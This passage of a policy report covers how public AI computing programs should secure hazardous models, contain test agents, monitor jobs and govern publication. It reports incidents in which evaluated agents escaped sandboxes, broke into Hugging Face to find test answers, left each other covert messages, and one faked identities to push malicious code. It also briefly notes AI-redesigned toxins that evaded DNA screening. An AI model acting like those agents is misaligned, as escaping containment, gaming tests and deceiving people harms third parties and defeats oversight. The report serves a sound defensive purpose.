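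Academic models are often far smaller. At two bytes per parameter, proposal A's model of 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about two minutes, compared with more than two hours for a terabyte. Bristol can limit the speed of users' transfers, and under a cap of one gigabyte a day, stealing proposal A's model would take 16 days. However, researchers often save only the changes that retraining made to a model. That file can be smaller than 100 megabytes, so someone could send it out on the first day without exceeding the cap. The facility therefore needs to control who can send files out, as well as how fast.

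### Agents that left their test environments

A project can cause harm even if no outsider steals anything from it, as several companies found in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal service that had one. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

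The agents were supposed to work separately, but they also used the software service to leave messages for one another. Many university clusters run a similar service, and agents could exchange messages even more easily through the clusters' shared storage. Cutting off the internet does not isolate agents that are still connected to everything else on the cluster.

Isolation can also fail through a simple mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. A contractor's test environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic had told the models there was no connection, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.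 The contractor, Irregular, is a specialist security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study. A university with fewer specialists should expect to make such mistakes too, and should test the isolation before each experiment.

The closest case to a public computing program happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had deliberately given agents internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people or organizations. One agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The behavior began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system through an anonymity network. The team stopped every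 run within an hour. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

The conditions were unusual because the agents were among the most capable in existence and some of their safeguards were off. Most runs still went as planned. Some of the tasks were also impossible or nearly so, which seems to have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere for solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An academic team can reduce this risk with little effort by checking that its tasks have solutions.

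Universities may not have long to prepare. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, then in early 2027 researchers will be able to download models comparable to those in the July tests.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to give agents no internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment. The prompt should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of describing the environment, since the description might be wrong. A monitor should end any run that goes outside those limits. An allocator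 could adopt these conditions for projects that test hacking agents.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

It is unclear whether European law requires such precautions during research. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, but it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers think the exemption covers testing. The Commission has nevertheless asked developers whether they run models in environments the models can't escape.

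Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports the opposing argument from people familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In early December the Commission was still studying the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Act's exclusion for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the argument may partly depend on how to treat a test that unintentionally left the laboratory.

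Both readings have merit. A broad exemption lets researchers study dangerous behavior without first satisfying rules meant for products. But an agent that attacks someone's servers does the same damage whether it is a product or an experiment. Even if the Commission wins, most academic teams would have no clear new duty, because the disputed obligations apply to developers who supply powerful models in Europe. Bristol tells users to comply with the Act where it is relevant and accepts no responsibility if they don't. An allocator that wants isolation should therefore make it a condition of the award.

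### Applying the Five Safes to a hazardous model

Programs can organize these conditions under the Five Safes, a framework that statistical agencies use to decide who can work with sensitive data. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended the framework, which covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

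For a safe project, reviewers approve a specific piece of research before it starts. Hazard review does the same for a model, but the approval should list both the question the team will study and the artifacts it will create. The task force also wanted a public register of each project's methods, data and expected results. For a hazardous project, a thief could learn from a full entry what to look for and when it would be ready, so the register should omit some details.

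The task force expected users to sign security agreements, complete training and accept monitoring. A team with a hazardous model should also give access to as few people as possible. A professor supervising the virology project needs to see the results but probably doesn't need a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and giving each outside evaluator only the access their role requires. Both measures would suit students, who often keep accounts long after their part of a project ends.

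A secure computing environment for an AI agent has to contain the agent as well as keep thieves out, because the agent may explore the network, search for passwords and leave messages. Environments for confidential records are designed to stop people from taking the records, on the assumption that the records will do nothing by themselves.

The comparison with hospitals is weakest for data, because a hospital can remove names from its records and still leave researchers something useful, while the virology team can't remove the dangerous knowledge from its model without ruining the experiment. But the team can still store the training data, the model and the test answers in separate places, so that one stolen password does not expose them all.

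In a statistical enclave, staff check that results do not identify anyone before releasing them. A reviewer can read a table with 50 rows, but not 100,000 chatbot replies. The research team could instead export overall scores and a small sample of harmless examples, and leave the full replies inside. Exporting the model's weights should require separate approval.

These measures protect files much better than they protect knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. If proposal C's team finds a simple new way to defeat safeguards, encrypted storage won't stop a team member from describing it to someone else. Approval should therefore include an agreement about whom the team can tell while the work is under way.

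### NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure

The task force planned two main zones for NAIRR. NAIRR-Open would be easy to access and follow the usual practices of open science. NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more protected environments with a common set of controls, under a specialist provider that would monitor security. The task force intended NAIRR-Secure mainly for legally protected information, such as health records and sensitive government data.

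The secure computing resources available so far are modest. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes a NAIRR Secure pilot for research on sensitive data, which the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead together. The NAIRR Pilot resource list for 2026 includes one secure environment, for "privacy-preserving statistical analysis of Federal data." Researchers need such resources. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner in the pilot, reports that researchers in fields from health care to agriculture can't get the data they need because of legitimate privacy limits. But none of these descriptions mentions hazardous models.

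Similar environments already exist elsewhere, so the basic technology is available. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), which houses Frontier, has one for health data, with physical and digital access controls, and researchers can bring in additional tools. In June 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) added a protected environment to an existing shared cluster (Bruch, 2026, *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*). The environment follows NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information outside government systems. SDSC leads NAIRR's new operations center, so the permanent program will have relevant experience to draw on.

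An environment built for health records may lack several things that work on a hazardous model would need. Retraining a large model takes many graphics processors, while a statistical analysis may need none. Staff would have to treat the model's weights as restricted data that must not leave the environment, even though they contain no patient names. Agents would need a separate network without the services that connect ordinary jobs to the rest of the cluster.

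The allocator also has to set the rules for protecting a hazardous model trained inside the facility, because the model has no outside owner to set them. When researchers borrow hospital records, by contrast, the hospital decides how they must protect the records and can demand them back. The task force gave the allocator some basis for taking this role, since it wanted NAIRR's operator to protect sensitive data according to its value and risk even where no federal regulation applies. NAIRR could define hazardous model weights as one category of such data.

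### A graded set of conditions

RAND's five security levels can help an allocator decide how much protection to require. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 should also stop organized criminals and disloyal insiders, and level 4 should also stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat those hackers' top-priority operations.

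The levels are based on informed judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and averaged their rough scores for which attackers could carry out which attacks. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct kinds of attack, so a facility would need many more measures than an allocator could list in an award. The table therefore shows the level each set of conditions aims for and does not certify that a cluster has reached it.

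| Condition | Ordinary cluster with extra rules | Restricted area | Isolated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable work | Proposal A's small deceptive model | The virology team's model | Proposal B's full model; capable hacking agents |
| Aim, by RAND's levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Users | Named people, no shared accounts | Named people whose access expires with the project | As before, with two people needed to copy weights |
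| Storage | Private project folder | Encrypted, with permissions checked by the host | Encrypted, with the key held by the host |
| Outside network | Normal, but no uploads of the model | Blocked except for approved transfers | None; staff bring software in beforehand |
| Logs | Ordinary job records | Also file access and transfers | Also live monitoring of agents |
| Files leaving | Team checks them | Host checks them | Host and a second reviewer check them |
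| End of project | Team confirms deletion | Host confirms deletion or takes custody | Host takes custody or destroys the key |
| Leak or unexpected ability | Report within 24 hours | Stop and report within 24 hours | Stop and report at once |

The allocator should choose a column based on what the artifact adds to what is already public. As RAND notes, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The virology team should protect its retrained model but need not secure the public model it started from. If its tests later show that the retrained model is no better at virology than public models, the allocator can relax the conditions.

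Encryption protects the model's weights if someone steals a disk or opens the wrong folder, but a job has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's account can decrypt them too. It is often safer to put the finished model behind an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, so that most of the team never needs permission to read the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more than its answers, though Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that allow some of this analysis without handing over the weights.

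Deleting a model means deleting every copy of it, including those that training programs save at intervals in case a job crashes. Twenty copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would occupy about 2.8 terabytes, and someone might overlook one. If the host has encrypted every copy with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable. Custody makes more sense than deletion when other scientists may need to check the findings. The host keeps one encrypted copy and ends the team's access, and the allocator names an official who must approve any later use.

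The duty to report unexpected abilities needs to define them with a number or an example, because researchers will otherwise disagree about what counts. The virology team could agree to stop if its model scored more than five points higher than the best public model on the hardest virology questions. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but the team would have to choose it before seeing the result.

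A university cluster with hundreds of outside users is unlikely to reach level 4 or 5. If a panel believes that a powerful state would seriously try to steal an artifact, the project belongs in a specialized government facility or needs a safer design. Even the isolated area would take considerable staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies with far more money can struggle to spare people for this work. Paying one or two facilities to run such an area would be more practical for NAIRR than expecting every provider to build one.

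### What the host facility can see

A scheduler normally records who submitted a job, when it ran, how many processors it used and whether it finished. Other tools measure memory, power and network traffic. With these records, a facility can tell that a project approved for 40 GPU-hours has used 4,000, or that somebody has sent a very large file to an unfamiliar address.

Reviewers can learn little about a job's purpose from its records. Proposal A's training run would take one processor about 20 minutes and would look like many other student jobs. The scheduler would not show whether the training text concerned viruses or poetry, or whether the finished model produced deceptive answers. File names might give a clue, but anyone with something to hide could change them. Job records are useful for catching projects that grow or send out large files, but poor at identifying undeclared hazardous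 work.

Network records can be more useful when agents misbehave. AISI's staff found their incident by noticing unusual traffic, before they had read what the agent was doing. But they found it three days late because they were using general security monitoring and had nothing that followed the test as it ran. OpenAI estimates that its monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had not switched it on for those tests.

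Facilities should also keep their records long enough to investigate incidents later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. A facility that deleted its logs after three months would have had no record of it by then. A year would be a sensible minimum for flagged projects. The logs need the same protection as the model, since a full record of the virology team's tests would contain the model's best answers.

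Reading users' files would reveal more, but it has considerable drawbacks. People keep patient records, unpublished discoveries and companies' data on public machines, and some have promised not to share them. A safety researcher might be drafting a paper that criticizes a government test, and Bristol's terms allow it to share project details and files with UKRI, or with the authorities where they require it. Researchers who thought staff were reading their files could move their work to a commercial cloud, where the allocator could not see it.

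A reasonable compromise would be to keep job and network records for everyone but monitor content only in flagged projects. The team would agree in advance to what is monitored. Software would do the routine checking, and a person would look at the files only after an alert or a credible complaint. That person would then tell the team, unless doing so would jeopardize an investigation. The person who judges an alert should not belong to the team. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed genuine warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and a researcher close to a deadline would be under even more pressure to dismiss an alert.

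### Changes during a project

The conditions that suit a project when it starts may not suit it a few months later. Because AI workloads are hard to predict, the NAIRR task force wanted to let researchers receive supplements, advances and transfers of computing time from other accounts. This flexibility is useful, but a transfer could move thousands of GPU-hours from a harmless project to a flagged one without anyone reading a new plan.

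The allocator should ask what the extra time is for. If the virology team wants another 40 GPU-hours to check its result by repeating the training run, a staff member could approve the request the same day. If it wants the hours to train a much more capable model, or to connect the existing one to software that designs DNA sequences, the lead reviewer should review the project again. The team may also need to move from the restricted area to the isolated one before it starts.

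New collaborators need a similar check. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells laboratories to review access whenever someone joins, leaves or changes roles, and warns that new collaborators or research uses may need fresh approval. The same rule would work for hazardous models, provided the facility removes departing members' access on the day they leave. Isambard-AI users can create additional accounts only for employees of institutions named on the grant, but a new employee of one of those institutions could still join without the panel knowing. Logging in from abroad may also raise an export-control question that did not exist when the team applied.

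Suspension works best if everyone knows beforehand who can order it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Few universities have staff on duty overnight and on weekends, so the isolated area should automatically stop a job when an agent reaches a forbidden address. Staff can decide whether to restart it when they return.

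A suspended team should lose the ability to run jobs and move files, but the facility should keep the files and logs intact. Deleting them would destroy the evidence and, on a machine without backups, perhaps a year of legitimate work. Bristol can discuss a suspension with the project's leader, which is a good start, but its terms set no deadline for a decision. The allocator's panel should decide within a few days whether the work can resume, and the team's deadline for using its GPU-hours should be paused in the meantime. A team that promptly reports its own mistake should not lose its award because of the mistake alone, since that would discourage other teams from reporting theirs.

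Serious incidents may need an outside investigator. Anthropic has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. An allocator could arrange in advance for a similar body to investigate, with permission to see confidential material. The applicant's university should also sign the conditions, because the host facility can lock a model on its own machine but cannot control a copy on a laboratory's server.

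## Publishing results and releasing models

When the virology team finishes its experiment, the host facility can restrict access to the retrained model, but the team will still want to publish and may have to. NAIRR and Isambard-AI both require researchers to make their results public, and neither program's published rules make an exception for dangerous results.

### The duty to publish

In its 2024 call, the NAIRR Pilot required all results to be open and publishable and asked applicants where and when they planned to publish. The only exception it offered was that researchers who expected to produce valuable intellectual property could look for a resource provider willing to accommodate them.

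The wording Columbia University now passes on to its researchers keeps the requirement and adds that teams should make all project products public "to the extent possible." A cautious team could argue that withholding a dangerous model is consistent with the rule because nobody can responsibly release one. A program officer could reply that "possible" refers to obstacles such as patient privacy or a software license.

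Isambard-AI's users promise the University of Bristol to share their "useful results" with the public, and a separate clause requires them to make all results freely available. If these terms are read literally, the virology team would break its contract by keeping its model private. Bristol would be unlikely to complain, but it may not be free to waive the requirement alone, because its grant from UKRI makes both it and UKRI responsible for ensuring that users promise to share useful results. Both would probably need to agree to an exception.

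Public funders have good reasons for these rules, since taxpayers have paid for the work and other scientists can check and reuse published results. NSF wants the research it funds to reach the public with as few constraints as the law allows. Bristol requires free results in the same clause that deals with British subsidy law, presumably because free computing is worth money and publication helps show that no company has kept the benefit for itself.

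Other openness rules allow exceptions. NASA (2023) expects researchers to share the software behind their findings, subject to its software release requirements. A template on DMPTool, a website for writing data management plans, asks applicants to list any data they will not share and cite the law, regulation or policy that exempts it. An allocator could add a similar exception in one sentence that requires teams to publish everything except the artifacts that an approved release plan restricts.

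### What a project can publish

A release plan should address each of a project's products separately. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, divides machine learning research into insights, data, models, code and interfaces, and suggests that researchers decide how far to release each one. The virology team's plan might look like this.

| Product | Likely decision | Reason |
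|---|---|---|
| Findings | Publish | Developers need to know how much the virology papers improved the model |
| Methods | Publish the design; hold back details that made the training unusually effective | Retraining is a familiar technique, but a much better recipe would be new |
| Code | Publish the scoring code and any standard training code | Both are easy to rewrite |
| Data | Describe the papers in general terms; keep the test answers private | A ready-made selection saves an attacker work, and published answers can end up in other models' training data |
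| Weights | Keep at the host facility | Anyone with a copy has the full ability |
| Harmful outputs | Publish a few harmless examples; restrict the rest | Correct answers to dangerous questions are useful without the model |

The paper could report that retraining raised the model's score on the hardest questions by eight points and that removing a tenth of the training papers eliminated most of the gain. A company could use that result to filter its own training data without seeing the model or any of its answers.

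Separating the dangerous part of a project from the publishable part can fail. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organization that withholds the part of its work it considers dangerous, but a student reconstructs the system from the rest. It also warns that merely announcing a new ability can sometimes be dangerous. Someone outside the team should therefore read the planned paper and estimate how much of the withheld material a competent reader could recover.

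### From full release to destruction

Full release is easiest to defend when the developers have reduced the hazard beforehand. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale described the company's approach to its protein model ESM3. The company tested the model on tasks related to misuse and asked outside experts to weigh the risks against the benefits. It also left viral sequences out of the training data and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. The model remained useful for most purposes but was less useful to vaccine researchers. Sofroniew called the decision cautious and said the company might include viral sequences in future models.

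Delaying publication gives other people time to prepare. Partnership on AI credits OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 with starting much of the debate about publication in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, citing concerns about misuse such as fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had published their own replica. The predicted surge in fake news from GPT-2 did not happen, which critics took as evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Supporters could reply that the delay let researchers study the risk before the full release.

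The value of delaying a release depends on how soon somebody else will publish an equivalent. Suppose an equivalent of proposal B's biological model will become public in 18 months, and criminals would attempt misuse at a steady rate. Releasing the model today gives them 18 extra months to misuse it. Waiting six months cuts that to 12, which prevents a third of the added harm, and possibly more if defenders use the time well. It also postpones the benefits by six months. A team that delays release can set a fixed date, wait for an event such as a rival's release, or agree to reconsider at regular intervals.

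Giving notice before publication works best when someone can fix the problem. A team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to keep their structure while evading the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz explains that the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test their screening and develop patches. The paper published in Science in October 2025 could therefore describe the patches as well as the weakness.

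Proposal C's red team could do the same for a flaw in a commercial chatbot. The researchers who developed automated jailbreaks on the Center for AI Safety's cluster told the affected companies before publishing in 2023. Companies could block the specific prompts in the paper, but the method could generate new ones, so advance notice provided less protection than a software patch usually does. Notice provides even less protection for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

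Sometimes there is no obvious company to tell. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight rather than a product that someone could patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government coordinator that would receive reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass them to the agencies or companies best able to respond before the public learned of them. Until one exists, an allocator could keep its own list of contacts. It should also set a deadline for the recipient, such as the 90 days common in software security, so that a slow company can't suppress an embarrassing result indefinitely.

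The Microsoft team used managed access for the parts of its study that remained dangerous after the patches. Science had rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team then arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to control access to the data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement as a tiered system. The nonprofit decides how much to share with each applicant, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave it an endowment to run the system. Science had never used tiered access before. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) still published a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, in an open-access journal.

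*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, extends the idea from papers to software and proposes stricter access for riskier tools. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies' workshop that tiered access is hard to apply to some tools, because a person either has a biological design system or doesn't, and anyone who has it can pass it on. Keeping the weights behind an online interface partly answers this objection, but few academic laboratories could afford to run the interface and check users for years after a project ends.

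Custody is simpler if nobody outside the host needs the model. UK LLC, a secure British service for data from long-running population studies, lets researchers bring AI models in but does not currently let them take models out. This protects privacy, because a model trained on people's records may reveal something about them. A facility could apply the same rule to a hazardous model. The team could still publish its findings, and other scientists could apply to check them at the facility.

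There appears to be no public case of a research team destroying an AI model because it was dangerous. The closest precedents concern privacy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. Once a copy of a model is destroyed, nobody can steal it, but others can still use the method if the team has published it. Destruction makes most sense for spare copies and for harmful replies that nobody will read again. If other scientists may need to check a model, an allocator could order that it be kept in custody for two years and then destroyed unless one of them has asked to use it.

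### RAND's procedure for deciding

A panel that knows its options still needs a way to choose among them. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for RAND's center on biological threats, which they describe in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*.

The lead researcher submits a short form with the proposal, which usually takes less than half an hour to fill in. The form asks whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create another example of a known one, or make an existing one worse. If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher describes the information, who could misuse it, how much harm they could do, and how the team would limit the risk. Researchers who answer no can skip these questions. The researcher also explains what society would lose if the team didn't do the work or kept the results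 private. The center's leaders then decide whether the project can start.

The team completes a longer form within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than halfway through the project. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. By then the team should know more about what it is producing. It scores the likelihood of several risks from 1 to 5. Answers about managing the consequences, such as whether anyone could detect misuse early, contribute to a separate consequence score, also from 1 to 5. The team averages and adjusts the scores, then finds the project's position on a five-by-five grid.

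| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For instance, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls into the intermediate group. The team completes both forms again before publication so that reviewers can compare the answers and catch anything unexpected. Leaders make the final decision, and can ask a board of internal and outside experts for advice on difficult cases.

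The grid is weakest for the cases that worry biosecurity specialists most. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that it can give a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance the same score. For a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harms would be $100 million and $10 billion. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely disasters, much as the panel did for proposal B. They tested the questions on scenarios and RAND projects but do not report how often different reviewers reached the same decision.

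An allocator would need to change when the longer form is due. The virology team's 40 GPU-hours would take ten hours on four GPUs, so the team could have a finished model seven weeks before the deadline. For AI projects, the form should be due before the first full training run. An allocator should also take the final decision away from the researcher's own organization, which benefits from the publication.

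### Who should decide, and when

Speakers at the National Academies' workshop mostly agreed that journals get involved too late. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, recalled the dispute over two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended withholding details of the mutations. A World Health Organization panel supported full publication, and the advisers' initial recommendation did not prevail. By the time of the dispute, the experiments were over and several people had already handled the manuscripts.

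Imperiale also said that the American Society for Microbiology's committee for reviewing sensitive papers had asked authors to make changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. Authors who dislike one journal's decision can submit the paper to another. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that AI researchers need journals even less, because they can post a model online at any stage, and some developers never submit a paper.

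The speakers disagreed about who should take over the job. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, suggested that funders could require risk guidance and reward responsible sharing. Brase doubted that government funders had the motivation or expertise to do this alone, and expected them to turn to research institutions. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic funder, thought the people building a model understood it best. Imperiale replied that researchers tend to be optimistic about their work and often don't recognize its risks. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad thought tiered access would be fairly easy to build, but didn't want researchers to have to build and run it.

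These positions are easier to reconcile for work on a public machine than they were at the workshop. The team knows what it has made, so it should propose a release plan. The allocator's hazard panel should approve the plan, because it has already studied the project and doesn't gain a publication from it. The host facility can then enforce the part of the plan that concerns files. Journals and repositories would remain a useful last check, especially for hazards nobody had noticed.

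The panel also needs a rule for disagreements. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, which took part in the Microsoft study, said reviewers' opinions varied widely before publication. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed more easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. But that instruction could lead reviewers to ignore rare disasters. A majority vote with written reasons would prevent one nervous member from deciding every case, while giving that member a chance to persuade the others.

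### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Restricting access to a model makes errors harder to find. If only the virology team can use its model, a scoring mistake could mislead every company that relies on the result. Approved outsiders can repeat the tests at the host facility, but there will be fewer of them than might have downloaded the model, and the allocator will have chosen them.

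Restricting access can also keep material from people trying to prevent harm. A small company that screens DNA orders may need the details of an attack as much as a large one does. Vinson wanted scientists with fewer resources to have a say in designing access rules, since a system that relies on reputation and personal contacts tends to favor famous universities. A company might also claim that its model is too dangerous to publish when it mainly wants to protect a product.

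Limits on publication hurt the careers of junior researchers most. A doctoral student needs papers to get a job, and some conferences may reject a paper whose data can't be shared. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of a paper, a short code computed from the file, before they release the paper itself. Anyone could later recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. It also suggests that researchers could keep a log of papers that a journal has accepted but agreed to delay, and show it to employers. The log would probably help a student more, because a hash proves only that the paper existed.

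The argument for restriction is that a panel that withholds a harmless model can release it later, but it can't get the copies back after releasing a dangerous one. The danger can also grow after publication, because a later tool might make an old dataset far more useful to an attacker. Some workshop participants therefore suggested starting with limited access and widening it as people learned more about the risks.

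That argument justifies much more caution about releasing weights and outputs than about publishing findings. Other scientists benefit mostly from learning what happened and why, which a team can usually explain without distributing the model. Restricting an artifact also does little good when releasing it would add almost no risk. The panel should have to justify each restriction and set a date for reviewing it. Overdue reviews should go to the same senior official who decides late cases.

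### Agreeing on terms before the award

Partnership on AI describes a team that discovers halfway through a project that some of its work would be dangerous to publish, but its funding requires it to publish everything. Under the current rules, the virology team could easily end up in that position. It would then have to break its agreement, release something it considered unsafe, or spend months negotiating while a student waited to graduate.

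The research team and the allocator have more options before the award. The team can choose a smaller model, decide which experiment will become a student's thesis, or withdraw if the restrictions are unacceptable, and the allocator can still refuse the application. Once there are results, the team has a strong reason to consider them safe, and the allocator has already provided most of what the team wanted.

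Existing procedures tend to address the terms of an award too late. UKRI's *AI open access call*, which offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in 2026, asked applicants how they would manage ethical issues. But successful applicants received the terms with their offer letter and accepted them by logging in and using the machine, so a researcher could agree to the rules on results without discussing them with anyone.

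The same call made applicants review up to five of one another's proposals. A full description of a hazardous model would therefore reach several competitors before the project began. The release plan should be a separate, confidential document that only the hazard panel and the host can read. It could be a page long and cover:

- each product the team expects to create, and whether it will publish, share or withhold it;
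- who must approve a change to the plan, and how quickly;
- which test results would tighten or relax the restrictions;
- whom the team will notify about a flaw, and how long it will wait before publishing;
- who will pay for custody or managed access after the project ends.

The plan should guarantee the team's right to publish its main findings, including unwelcome ones, unless the panel identifies a specific danger in the text. Without that guarantee, a government or company that disliked a result could try to suppress it by calling it hazardous. For most flagged projects, the panel could read the paper within two weeks, and the team could submit it to a journal if the panel did not object in that time.

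### Enforcement after the machine time is gone

Publication often comes months after a team has used its last GPU-hour, when the allocator can no longer use its simplest sanction, suspending access. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a British minister's parliamentary answer about copyright, lists possible responses to a breach of AIRR's conditions, including an investigation by the host, suspending or ending access, withdrawing computing time and contractual remedies. Suspension is a serious threat to a team in the middle of a training run, but it matters little to a team that has downloaded its finished model and is writing the paper on a laptop.

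Bristol can sue a user's institution for losses caused by a breach, including harm to Bristol's reputation. But if a leaked model made an attack slightly more likely, most of the harm would fall on third parties, and Bristol might have difficulty proving any loss of its own.

The most reliable protection is to keep the artifact on systems the host controls. A team that never receives the weights can't publish them by accident, and no one has to prove a breach afterwards. For a jailbreak method that a researcher can remember, the allocator has to rely on the agreement and on the researcher's interest in honoring it.

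Future awards provide some of that interest. UKRI's grant terms for Isambard-AI let the funder ask about the results for up to seven years after the grant ends, and bar new applications from a grant holder whose final report is overdue. These terms apply to Bristol's grant for the machine, not to the machine's users, but an allocator could adopt both for flagged projects. A team would get no more computing time until it had listed what it published, what it withheld and where every remaining copy was. It would also have to quote its award number in any paper, so that staff could find the paper and compare it with the plan.

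A ban on future awards will matter to a laboratory that depends on public machines, but will hardly affect one with its own cluster or a student about to leave research. The university should therefore sign the release plan as well as the security conditions, since it will remain after the student leaves. If a team publishes something it had agreed to withhold, the allocator should immediately ask the hosting site to remove it and warn anyone who could reduce the damage. It can decide the penalty later, with the same leniency for mistakes that a team reports promptly.
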